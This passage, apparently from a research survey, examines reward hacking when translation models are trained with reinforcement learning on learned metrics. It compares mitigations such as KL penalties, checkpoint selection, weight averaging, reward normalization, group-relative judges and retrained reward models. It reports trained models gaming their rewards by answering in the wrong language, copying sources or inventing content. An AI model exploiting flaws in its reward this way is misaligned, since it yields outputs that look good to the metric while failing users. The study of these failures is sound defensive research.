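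The change in length is much larger, and in the opposite direction from MT-R1-Zero's. Without the penalty, Ye and colleagues' outputs were less than half as long. The two results would both make sense if the penalty keeps the length close to the starting model's. Ye and colleagues had first trained their model to reason at length, and the penalty preserved this. MT-R1-Zero started from a base model without such training, and the penalty stopped its reasoning from getting longer.

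A large weight can also hold back learning. *OneQuery* (2026), which trained one model to translate, correct and interpret shopping queries, reports consistently worse performance with a weight of 0.1. It attributes this to the policy staying too close to the fine-tuned starting model.

The most direct test of hacking comes from outside translation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, then used the smaller models' scores as the reward for training chatbots. When the smaller models scored without reasoning first, the reward kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's ratings began to fall. KL weights from 0 to 0.1 all led to similar hacking.

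No translation study seems to have varied the KL weight and then counted outputs in the wrong language or asked people to judge the translations. A weight of 0.01 or less clearly cannot replace a language gate, since LLaMAX collapsed with such a weight and recovered with a gate. A larger weight might prevent the collapse, but it might also prevent much of the improvement.

### Stopping at the best checkpoint

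Early stopping needs no change to the reward or the training. Researchers save the model at intervals, score each checkpoint on separate development data, and keep the best one. He et al. used test sentences from WMT 2021 as development data for the high-resource languages and from FLORES-200 for the low-resource ones.

Choosing among checkpoints works when quality rises before it falls, as it did in two of the four settings with the first reward. It couldn't help low-resource NLLB, where BLEURT fell from the start. The starting model was then the best one available, but the reported trained checkpoint scored 18 points lower on the test set. The starting model should always be among the candidates, so that it can be chosen when training only lowers quality.

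Even then, stopping early only avoids the damage. It gives up any improvement that a better reward would still have produced, such as the gain the same model made with RAFT+'s rules.

The metric used to select checkpoints also matters. COMET scored the collapsed NLLB model higher than the original, so selecting by COMET could have kept the collapsed model. The developers of MiLMMT-46 measured their reward on 1,000 held-out sentences every 50 steps, and it rose early and then levelled off. Testing on held-out sentences can reveal a model that has memorised its training sentences, but a policy that exploits the reward metric will usually get high rewards on new sentences as well.

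A single stopping point may not suit every language, since English–Ukrainian improved in the same NLLB run that ruined the other three directions. Counting wrong-language outputs separately for each direction would be an easy additional check.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging is applied after training. It combines each parameter of the fine-tuned starting model with the same parameter of the model after reinforcement learning:

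θ = α · θ(SFT) + (1 − α) · θ(RL)

Setting α = 0 gives the model after reinforcement learning, and α = 1 gives the starting model. Researchers can try several values with little compute because no further training is needed.

*Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* applies this method to MiLMMT-46, Xiaomi's family of translation models for 46 languages, which come in sizes of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised fine-tuned models and used the source sentences from their fine-tuning data, without the reference translations.

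GRPO sampled eight translations for each source sentence that passed their filter. The reward was the language-gated average of xCOMET and COMETKiwi described earlier, using the XXL versions of both metrics without a reference. Training made three passes over the data with a KL weight of 0.001, a tenth of Liu and colleagues' weight. In the earlier example with 40 tokens, this weight gives a penalty of only 0.0001. The final models are equal averages of the parameters from before and after this training.

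The table shows how averaging changed scores relative to the models straight after reinforcement learning. The scores are for FLORES+ translations from and into English and Chinese, and xCOMET here uses the reference translation.

| Model size | spBLEU regained | xCOMET given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.79 | 0.53 |
| 4 billion | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 4.21 | 0.54 |

On average, the final models scored 1.17 points higher than the starting models on this version of xCOMET and 1.21 points lower on spBLEU. Together with the table, this means that reinforcement learning had raised xCOMET by about 1.7 points and lowered spBLEU by about 4.8. Averaging recovered three quarters of the lost spBLEU and kept two thirds of the xCOMET gain. Using each model for half of the sentences would have recovered only about half of the lost spBLEU and kept about half of the xCOMET gain.

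Moving further towards the starting model was less worthwhile. For the largest model, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 regained another 1.31 spBLEU points but lowered xCOMET by 0.55. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 regained only 0.37 spBLEU points and lowered xCOMET by another 0.39.

The developers also tried pulling the 4-billion-parameter model more strongly during training, towards a better model instead of its starting point. They kept the same reward and added a distillation term that penalizes the model for giving the tokens it generates a higher probability than the finished 12-billion-parameter model does. The first row of this table is calculated from the differences above.

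| 4-billion-parameter model | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| after reinforcement learning | 30.26 | 91.47 |
| with distillation, weight 0.001 | 30.20 | 91.47 |
| with distillation, weight 1 | 33.98 | 90.98 |
| averaged half and half | 33.96 | 90.91 |

A distillation weight of 0.001 had almost no effect, while a weight of 1 led to nearly the same scores as averaging. This weight isn't directly comparable to the KL penalty's, because the two terms use different formulas and compare the policy with different models. Still, these results suggest that the KL penalty of 0.001 also did little, and that the restraint in MiLMMT-46 came mainly from the language gate and the averaging.

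These results don't show that averaging can repair a hacked model. The language gate was active throughout training, so there was probably no collapse to reverse. Averaging the collapsed LLaMAX with its original weights would be a better test. The averaged model could still write mostly in the wrong language, since behaviour doesn't necessarily change in proportion to the weights.

### Was the lost spBLEU drift or rewording?

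MiLMMT-46's developers consider the final drop of 1.21 spBLEU points less informative than the gains on learned metrics, because spBLEU can penalise valid translations that differ from the reference. xCOMET scores rose even when the metric was given the reference, which supports their view. But the same xCOMET model, without the reference, supplied half of the reward, so the two scores probably share many errors.

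Other systems show that low overlap with the reference translations doesn't have to mean bad translation. In translation from English into the other languages, GPT-5 scored 38.42 on spBLEU, which measures this overlap, while the largest MiLMMT-46 model before reinforcement learning scored 41.24. Their xCOMET scores were close, at 93.06 for GPT-5 and 93.46 for the MiLMMT-46 model.

However, a model can have both higher quality and higher overlap. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the same MiLMMT-46 model on both spBLEU (42.42) and xCOMET (94.17). Some of its overlap could come from training on the FLORES translations, which have been public for years.

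Averaging provides better evidence because it compares versions of the same model. It restored three quarters of the lost overlap and removed only a third of the xCOMET gain. If the new wording had been necessary for the higher scores, undoing most of it should have removed most of the gain. Much of the rewording was therefore unnecessary, at least as measured by xCOMET.

Unnecessary rewording can be harmless. The developers report no human evaluation, so we can't tell how many changes only swapped one good wording for another and how many added errors that xCOMET missed. Bilingual raters could compare the models' translations from before and after averaging, using the sentences where the wording differs most.

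## Do combined, relative or retrained rewards resist hacking better?

KL penalties, early stopping and weight averaging limit how far a translator can exploit errors in its reward, but they don't correct them. Other methods change the reward itself. Researchers combine several scores so that one can make up for another's errors, score a group of translations side by side, or retrain the reward model on the translator's latest outputs. Each method has outperformed a simpler reward in at least one experiment. But combining scores doesn't help with an error they all share, and side-by-side scoring doesn't catch a fault that appears in every translation in the group.

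### The reward that varies most dominates

The simplest combination is a sum, as in MT-R1-Zero's mix of BLEU and COMETKiwi. Google's TranslateGemma also learned from several rewards at once. A sum looks even-handed, but GRPO uses only the differences between outputs in a group, so a score that hardly varies has little influence. *MO-GRPO* proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

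Corr(Rᵢ, A) = σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the sum.

The researchers trained models to translate from English to Chinese with two rewards, BLEURT and a readability score called TRank. On social media texts, a Llama model's translations had a standard deviation of 0.096 on BLEURT and 1.047 on TRank. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the advantage would have a correlation of 0.09 with BLEURT and more than 0.99 with TRank. This suggests that the model was learning almost entirely from readability, though the estimate is rough because the deviations are between different sentences, not within one group.

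The proposed method, also called MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

A = sum over all rewards of (Rᵢ − mean(Rᵢ)) / std(Rᵢ)

With two uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Here is an invented group in which one output is in English instead of Chinese, with higher readability scores for easier text:

| Output | BLEURT | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
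|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.74 | 2.0 | −0.91 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 2.4 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 2.2 | −0.64 | −0.45 |
| English | 0.50 | 3.4 | 1.66 | 0.02 |

GRPO strongly reinforces the English output. MO-GRPO barely reinforces it, but doesn't make English less likely either, because the output's higher readability score roughly cancels its lower BLEURT score.

### Normalizing the rewards or fixing one by hand

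In the real experiment, the Llama model wrote mostly in languages other than Chinese after GRPO training, and the readability score overrated these outputs. The researchers also tried fixing this by hand, giving the worst readability score to any output that the language identifier langdetect did not recognise as Chinese. The table shows results with and without this penalty. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's.

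| Training | Not Chinese, no penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty | Preferred, no penalty | Preferred, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO reduced the share of wrong-language outputs to well below its starting level without any language rule. But ordinary GRPO with the language penalty scored about as well with the judge and produced fewer such outputs, so a language check was enough to fix this exploit. MO-GRPO's normalization is more useful when nobody knows in advance which exploit to forbid.

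The language figures are approximate. They are relative to 851, the number of reference translations that langdetect recognised as Chinese, although the test set has 997 sentences. The penalty also relied on langdetect, so the figures with the penalty could look too good. The judge's preferences make a large error unlikely.

GRPO failed just as badly when it did not divide by the standard deviation, so the rewards' unequal scales caused the failure. A KL weight of 0.04, four times the weight that failed with LLaMAX, did not prevent it either. In a separate English–Japanese test, the researchers normalized the rewards with fixed means and deviations measured on older data, which also avoided hacking. Giving each reward a reasonable scale seems to matter more than recalculating that scale for every group.

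MO-GRPO worked here because BLEURT gave low scores to the outputs that the readability score overrated. MO-GRPO can't correct an error that all the rewards share. MetricX and xCOMET both gave high scores to the Korean translation of the gymnastics sentence, so training on a normalized sum of the two could still reinforce that translation.

MO-GRPO may also fail to correct a model that already answers in the wrong language. In English–Japanese training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer in English and ended with 0.60 on BLEURT and 0.90 on readability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had almost the same scores before training, 0.59 and 0.89, so it may have been answering in English from the start. MO-GRPO raised its BLEURT score only to 0.62 and left readability at 0.89. The researchers didn't report the language of these outputs.

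No people rated the translations, and the judge's preferences are sometimes hard to explain. After MO-GRPO training, a Qwen model translating into Japanese still scored 0.67 on BLEURT, and its readability score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the new translations 88.8% of the time.

### What normalization costs

MO-GRPO needs almost no extra computation, but it gives every reward equal weight, including one that is mostly noise. If four translations are about equally readable, random differences in their readability scores count as much as real differences in accuracy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found the same problem with GRPO's own normalization.

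Equal weights can also stop learning when rewards conflict. In a chatbot experiment, the researchers combined a quality score that favoured long answers with a reward for staying close to the reference's length. Ordinary GRPO raised a Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome, but training achieved very little.

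*GDPO* (2026) proposes the same normalization, then a second one across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that such methods still weight the rewards implicitly and don't resolve conflicts between them.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one large-scale reward supplies about 91% of the total variance, including covariances. Its remedy changes only the number GRPO divides by and leaves the total reward unchanged. The output with the highest total therefore still gets the highest advantage, so this method could not have stopped the readability exploit.

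### Choosing the weights by hand

Researchers can instead weight each reward, but they have to find weights that work. *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör, 2026) combined BLEU (weight 0.3), COMET (0.4), a diversity reward (0.2) and a length penalty (0.1) to encourage a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a richer vocabulary in literary translation. In one version, the diversity reward was 1 minus the output's average BLEU overlap with the other outputs in its group.

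Early runs produced much longer translations because longer texts contain more distinct word sequences. A length penalty was then added, equal to the absolute value of ln(output length / reference length), capped at 2. A translation twice or half as long as the reference loses 0.69 before weighting. The cap keeps extreme lengths from outweighing the other rewards.

Tripling the diversity weight to 0.6 and reducing the BLEU and COMET reward weights to 0.15 each lowered the English–Turkish BLEU score from 9.04 to 3.34 and BLEURT from 0.632 to 0.544. The diversity reward had first replaced repetitive wording with excessive length, and at the higher weight it led to poor translation. An output in the wrong language would also score as very diverse, since it shares few words with the rest of its group. Only BLEU and COMET, which both use the reference here, would penalize it.

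### Does a similarity score invite copying?

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* uses the average of two scores that need no reference as its reward. The first is the COMETKiwi score, and the second is the cosine similarity between the source and output vectors from LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder. The researchers included LaBSE to guard against fluent translations that are unfaithful to the source.

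Like WALAR's alignment score, however, LaBSE increases the reward for copying, because an exact copy of the source has the maximum similarity of 1. Suppose a correct translation scores 0.88 on LaBSE and 0.80 on COMETKiwi, for an average of 0.84. A copy would earn a higher reward if COMETKiwi scored it above 0.68.

The researchers didn't count copies or check the language of the outputs after training, so the paper doesn't show whether this happened. Before training, they tested the reward on six versions of each sentence: a human translation, four increasingly damaged ones and a nonsensical one. The reward ranked these well, with an average correlation of 0.93 with their quality, but none of them was a copy of the source.

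The translation scores give some indirect evidence that the models did not copy English sentences on a large scale, because copying would have lowered the scores. The researchers trained NLLB models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters to translate from English into 13 languages. After about 3,000 steps, chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, had risen for every language at both sizes. The largest gain was 5.0 points, for Traditional Chinese.

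NLLB collapsed when He and colleagues trained it on QE rewards for low-resource languages, but LaBSE may not explain why the newer study had a different result. That study also trained only a small set of added parameters and kept the best checkpoint, and it didn't include a run with COMETKiwi alone to isolate LaBSE's effect.

In runs of 10,000 steps, chrF++ fell below 2 in the Tibetan collapse described earlier. The researchers attribute this to shrinking differences between rewards, but copying the source text would also have produced similarly low chrF++ scores, because English and Tibetan share almost no characters. COMETKiwi correlated with quality at only 0.12 in the Tibetan test, so it may not have offset LaBSE's high scores for copies. Reading some of the collapsed outputs would show which explanation is right.

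A small human test supports only the largest gain, which was for Traditional Chinese. One annotator per language compared 50 pairs of translations. The Traditional Chinese annotator preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs and the original in 8%, while the Bengali, Turkish and Polish annotators showed no clear preference. The method needs only one graphics processor and no parallel text. The study provides no evidence that adding LaBSE prevents hacking.

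### Scoring translations side by side

Adding scores together still means rating each translation separately. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, argue that this suits GRPO poorly, because GRPO learns from how the outputs in a group compare. They found that language models often give several translations the top mark, which creates ties that GRPO can't learn from. Depending on the dataset, DeepSeek-R1 gave the top mark to 19–47% of translations when it rated them separately and to 3–13% when it rated them together.

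In one example, a Chinese restaurant sign offers a "seven-five discount", which means customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave both the wrong translation, "75% off", and the correct one, "25% off", 10 out of 10 when it rated them separately. When it rated them side by side, the wrong translation scored 1 and the correct one still scored 10.

Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 are too slow to score every group of translations during training, so the researchers trained a smaller judge called GRRM (Group Relative Reward Model). They started with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and about 18,800 Chinese–English examples, each with two to four candidate translations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had compared and ranked. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate these comparisons.

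GRRM then improved through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the share of candidate pairs it put in the same order as Gemini, including ties. Four translations make six pairs, so five correct pairs would score 0.83. The reward also included credit for getting the gaps between scores right, and it was zero if GRRM's written ranking contradicted its scores.

On five sets of translations with human ratings, GRRM ordered an average of 62.5% of pairs correctly and COMETKiwi-XXL 62.8%. GRRM's advantage came from a sixth set with idioms, slang and technical terms, where it scored 73.9% and COMETKiwi-XXL 46.7%. Each pair in that set contained a human reference and a machine translation, and the researchers assumed the human one was always better. About half of GRRM's training groups had also included a human reference, so it may partly have learned to recognise human writing.

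### When a judge rewards English for every language

The researchers then trained the same translator with GRRM and with each of four rewards that score one output at a time. The table shows scores from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, for translation from Chinese into English, from English into Chinese, and from English into seven European languages. The last column gives BLEURT scores for those seven languages.

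| Reward | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | English to seven languages | BLEURT, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (after SFT) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 | 57.14 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 | 66.55 |
| COMETKiwi | 88.78 | 84.50 | 75.40 | 61.44 |
| preference model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 | 56.53 |
| written judge, one output at a time | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 | 27.53 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 | 64.65 |

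The written judge is a 7-billion-parameter model that analyses each translation separately before scoring it. Training with this judge improved translation into English but ruined translation out of English, because the translator learned to answer in English whatever the target language. The judge's rewards climbed close to the maximum early in training. Its training data didn't cover the seven European languages, but that can't fully explain the failure, because English–Chinese translation also collapsed and the data covered both languages.

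GRRM prevented this failure, probably because an English output stands out next to German ones. But scoring outputs separately doesn't always lead to collapse. BLEURT and COMETKiwi also score them separately, and both improved the translator in all directions. BLEURT came within two points of GRRM on the seven languages, though it used reference translations.

The starting model matters too. The translator in the table had learned to reason during SFT, using only Chinese–English data. When the researchers started from a translator that didn't reason and had been trained on more languages, the preference model reached 78.21 on the seven languages, almost as high as GRRM's 78.88. The written judge failed again, scoring 7.13.

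GRRM protects against hacking only if at least one output in the group is acceptable. If all four outputs are in English, GRRM can still rank one of them first, and GRPO will reinforce it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relative scores can't penalise a group in which every output is bad, and suggest adding an absolute quality score. A language gate would be a simple form of such a score.

The training method may also have helped. The researchers found that ordinary GRPO often became unstable midway through training, so they added a likelihood term that reinforces above-average outputs. The results therefore don't show how well GRRM would work with ordinary GRPO.

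No humans rated the final translations. GRRM learned from one language model and was evaluated by others, which may share the first model's preferences. Reference-based MetricX scores support the improvement over SFT, with the average penalty across the seven languages falling from 6.02 to 3.41 points.

GRRM writes a comparison for every group, which is much slower than running COMETKiwi but faster than writing a separate analysis of each output. Training it also requires rankings from a stronger model, and it may become less accurate with groups of more than four outputs.

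### Retraining the reward as the translator changes

A reward model can work well at first but fail once the translator's outputs no longer resemble the reward model's training data. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with Chinese video subtitles. They trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's English translations to those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and it chose correctly 99.5% of the time. They then used it to train Qwen with GRPO.

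The reward rose throughout, but GPT-4o's ratings showed Qwen catching up with the stronger translations and then falling behind again. Qwen had begun to add content not in the subtitles, and the reward model gave it high scores. The researchers don't say how often this happened.

They explain that the reward model had been trained only on the original Qwen's weaknesses and couldn't assess the new ones. The 99.5% accuracy suggests that the reward model may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o and Qwen probably differ in style as well as quality. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a similar problem when human references were always the preferred translations.

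RIVAL retrains the reward model between rounds of translator training. The two models have opposite goals, which the researchers write as

min over r, max over p: average r(*x*, *y*) − average r(*x*, *y*ₛ)

Here *y* is a translation sampled from the policy p, and *y*ₛ is one by the stronger translator. In each round, the researchers first hold p fixed and train the reward model r to score *y* lower and *y*ₛ higher. They then hold r fixed and train p with GRPO to raise its scores.

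Suppose the translator has learned to invent content and earns 2.5 points for it, while the stronger translation earns 2.0. In the next round, the invented content appears among the weaker examples, so retraining lowers its score. Retraining also reuses some outputs from earlier rounds, which should make old exploits less likely to return. But the reward model can learn about a new exploit only after the translator has started using it.

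The table shows results for subtitles, with GPT-4o's ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Model | GPT-4o rating | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Retraining the reward model was followed by a large improvement in round 2, but in round 3 the rating fell while COMETKiwi still rose slightly. Retraining therefore seems to have delayed hacking rather than prevented it, although both scores were still higher in round 3 than after SFT. Part of the gain in round 2 could also come from the extra training, so a fair comparison would continue training with the original reward model for equally long.

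The ratings also can't show whether the invented content disappeared. GPT-4o's Chinese-language instructions cover accuracy, completeness, coherence and style, but they don't allow accuracy deductions for additions that make logical sense. A translator that learned to invent more plausible content could therefore get a better rating. Three human raters gave scores similar to GPT-4o's, but the researchers don't report a separate count of additions.

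### Adding a predicted BLEU score

Li and colleagues suspected that comparisons alone left the translator too much freedom, so they also trained the reward model to predict a translation's BLEU score, which they call a quantitative reward. Because the reward model predicts BLEU instead of computing it, it can score new outputs without a reference.

In tests on WMT data for English–Chinese, training with comparisons alone raised COMETKiwi from 69.64 to 71.91 between rounds 1 and 3 but lowered BLEU from 33.34 to 30.14. When training also used the predicted BLEU score, COMETKiwi rose from 69.12 to 72.60 and BLEU from 34.76 to 39.39. As with MT-R1-Zero's mixed reward, keeping closer to the references' wording therefore didn't prevent gains on COMETKiwi.

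The researchers didn't test the predicted BLEU score on subtitles, where they had seen invented content and the drop in round 3. It might have helped there, since added words usually lower BLEU. But the prediction comes from the same network as the comparison score, so a translator could learn to exploit both.

RIVAL needs the most compute of these methods. Its reward model has 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the translator, and the researchers retrained it in every round on 64 processors. The translator also got worse at English–German, a language pair outside its training. Its COMETKiwi score fell from 71.53 to 68.74 after three rounds with both rewards, though SFT lowered it further, to 67.88.

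## Are the improvements real, and how can one tell?

Many studies of metric rewards evaluate the trained model with the reward itself or a closely related metric. The main metrics reported for MiLMMT-46, for example, were also its rewards. Such scores can be misleading, since COMET rose for one NLLB model while its translations collapsed. Where people have rated the outputs, training usually improved them, though often by less than one would expect from the metrics. Few of these ratings separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before it.

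### How tuning on a metric distorts its scores

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It occurs when the same metric helps produce a translation and then scores it, so the metric's errors affect both the translation and its score. The interference is direct if the metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect if it influences the model's weights through the training data or the training signal.

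The researchers tested one case of each. In the direct case, Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translator, generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence. The researchers used a metric to score each candidate against the others, as if the others were references, and kept the one with the highest average score, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The table shows English–Chinese results on the WMT 2023 test set. MetricX scores are penalty points, so lower is better.

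| Metric that chose the output | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Outputs scored highest on whichever metric was used to choose them. Choosing with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point but lowered BLEURT, chrF and BLEU. By an earlier rule of thumb, people would prefer a system with a COMET lead of that size more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this is too optimistic under interference, as when COMET is used both to choose the outputs and to score them.

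When Tower-v2 was compared with its 70-billion-parameter version, and no metric had influenced the outputs, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70% of sentences. When COMET was used to choose the outputs, agreement fell to about 63%, and for about a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Sentences whose chrF score stayed the same gained almost two COMET points on average.

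chrF is a poor judge of paraphrases, so this could simply mean that COMET had chosen better wording. The researchers therefore made a similar comparison with human ratings from WMT 2024, and found the same distortion. They show it in a plot and don't give a single figure for the lost agreement. In that competition, the Tower-v2 system that used COMET to choose its outputs came first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

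For the indirect case, they trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translation pairs selected with a QE metric from a pool of 10 million. Filtering mostly improved scores across the metrics. Selecting the pairs with COMETKiwi raised not only the COMETKiwi score, from 67.79 to 72.99, but also BLEU, from 21.70 to 26.16. However, on COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, the best score went to the model whose data had been selected with that same metric, so we can't tell from these scores which filter works best.

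None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. Pombal and colleagues expect indirect interference to be weaker, and reinforcement learning is indirect because it changes the weights. But unlike a data filter, reinforcement learning repeatedly scores the model's newest outputs, so its effect on the scores is probably closer to that of choosing outputs directly.

### Why a second metric may not help

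Researchers often check improvements by training on one metric and evaluating with another. This works only if the two metrics make different errors, but most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data. Selecting Tower-v2's outputs with BLEURT shifted the relationship between COMET and chrF in much the same way as selecting them with COMET, though by less. COMET and BLEURT scores correlate at 0.75 across individual translations.

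A simple model shows how a second metric can also overstate the improvement. Suppose each metric's score is the true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If training raises the first metric by 1 point by favouring translations it scores highly, then on average 0.5 of that is quality and 0.5 is error. A second metric with unrelated errors would rise by 0.5, matching the true improvement. If its errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the first metric's, it would rise by 0.8 and overstate the improvement by 60%.

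### Correcting the scores with MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It learns how the interfering metric normally relates to other metrics, then uses those metrics to estimate what the interfering metric's score should have been.

They tested it on the WMT 2024 system that had used COMET. Using translations that the same model produced without COMET selection, they trained a random forest (a large set of small decision trees) to predict each translation's COMET score from its chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. They then replaced the COMET scores of every system they wanted to rank with the forest's predictions. If translations with similar scores on the other four metrics normally get 0.86 on COMET, a tuned translation that gets 0.89 would be lowered to about 0.86.

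The next table shows how well each metric ranked the COMET-tuned system against its competitors, measured by soft pairwise accuracy. This is 1 if the metric's scores and the human ratings give equal confidence about which system in each pair is better.

| Score | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
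| COMET, unadjusted | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST leads ordinary COMET by just 0.0001 across all competitors, and by somewhat more among the strongest systems, where the ranking matters most. A version that was trained on all the other competitors' translations and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.866 across all competitors. But this was the best of many versions tried on the same data, so part of its lead may be luck.

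The other rows matter more in practice. Replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX made the ranking slightly worse, even though neither had been used to choose the outputs. chrF ranked much less accurately than any learned metric, so a metric can be free of interference and still rank poorly.

MINTADJUST may also work less well after reinforcement learning, which can produce outputs unlike any in the forest's training data. A fluent translation into the wrong language might have high xCOMET and MetricX scores but almost no overlap with the reference. If the training data doesn't include that combination, the forest's prediction is unreliable.

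### Five rewards and a human test

Google's TranslateGemma has one of the broadest human evaluations of a translator trained with metric rewards. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), its developers started from the general-purpose Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these on human and synthetic translations, then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards:

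| Reward | What it scores | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 without a reference | 5 minus the predicted penalty | whole output |
| AutoMQM | errors that a Gemma model finds after training on WMT's MQM ratings | error spans |
| chrF, doubled | overlap with a synthetic reference | whole output |
| naturalness judge | phrases that don't sound like a native speaker's | error spans |
| general reward model | many skills, including reasoning and following instructions | whole output |

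The training algorithm computes one advantage from the whole-output rewards and gives it to every token. It adds the advantages from the error spans, so a token inside an error is penalised more than the tokens around it. It then normalises the sums across the batch. The naturalness judge is the model the translator was trained from, instructed to look for unnatural phrases except where the source is unnatural.

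WMT24++ is a test set with 55 language pairs, all from English. At 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 had an average MetricX penalty of 4.04 on this set and TranslateGemma had 3.09. COMET rose from 83.1 to 84.4. The smaller models improved by similar or larger amounts, and MetricX improved for all 55 pairs.

COMET is only a partly independent check on these models. The developers point out that it was not a reward, but it was trained on many of the same human ratings as MetricX, which was. MetricX had also been used earlier to pick the best of 128 Gemini translations of each source sentence for the synthetic data. The two metrics disagreed on a small test with text in images, where the 12-billion-parameter model's MetricX penalty improved from 2.33 to 2.08 but its COMET score fell from 74.9 to 72.8.

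Professional translators then used MQM to mark errors in translations of WMT 2025 texts in ten language pairs. For each document, the same person rated every system's translation. Lower scores are better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | Difference at 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | −1.7 | 15.8 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 4.6 |
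| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 8.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 | 8.5 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 5.2 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 | 11.4 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | +1.8 | 15.7 |

The larger TranslateGemma beat Gemma 3 on seven pairs, roughly matched it on the two with German as the target, and was worse on Japanese–English. Averaged over the ten pairs, its error score was 5.85, compared with 6.43 for Gemma 3. That 9% drop is a real improvement, but the MetricX penalty had fallen by 24% on the other test set.

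The gap between metric scores and human judgments is clearest for English–German. MetricX had improved from 1.63 to 1.19, but the human translators found no improvement. The two evaluations used different texts, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

The Japanese–English decline came from mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. WMT24++ has no pairs into English, so the automatic test could not have revealed this. The rewards may also have failed to penalize these mistranslations, because a Japanese name in Chinese characters can often be read in several ways and a QE metric has only the source to check the reading against.

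The results for the smaller model, TranslateGemma 12B, raise more doubt about the metrics. On WMT24++, it scored better than Gemma 3 27B on both MetricX and COMET, which the developers present as a gain in efficiency. In the human evaluation, it was worse on seven of the ten language pairs, level on one and better on two, and its average score was 7.94 against 6.43 (lower is better). The WMT 2025 texts used in that evaluation were harder, which may have hurt the smaller model more, but the ratings don't support the claim that it is the better translator.

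These results also can't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the report's main tables compare only Gemma 3 with the finished TranslateGemma and give no scores for the model after SFT alone. SFT on selected Gemini translations could account for much of the gain, and either stage could have caused the errors in names. Ramos and colleagues ran smaller tests but measured the effect of reinforcement learning more directly, by having translators rate models from before and after it.

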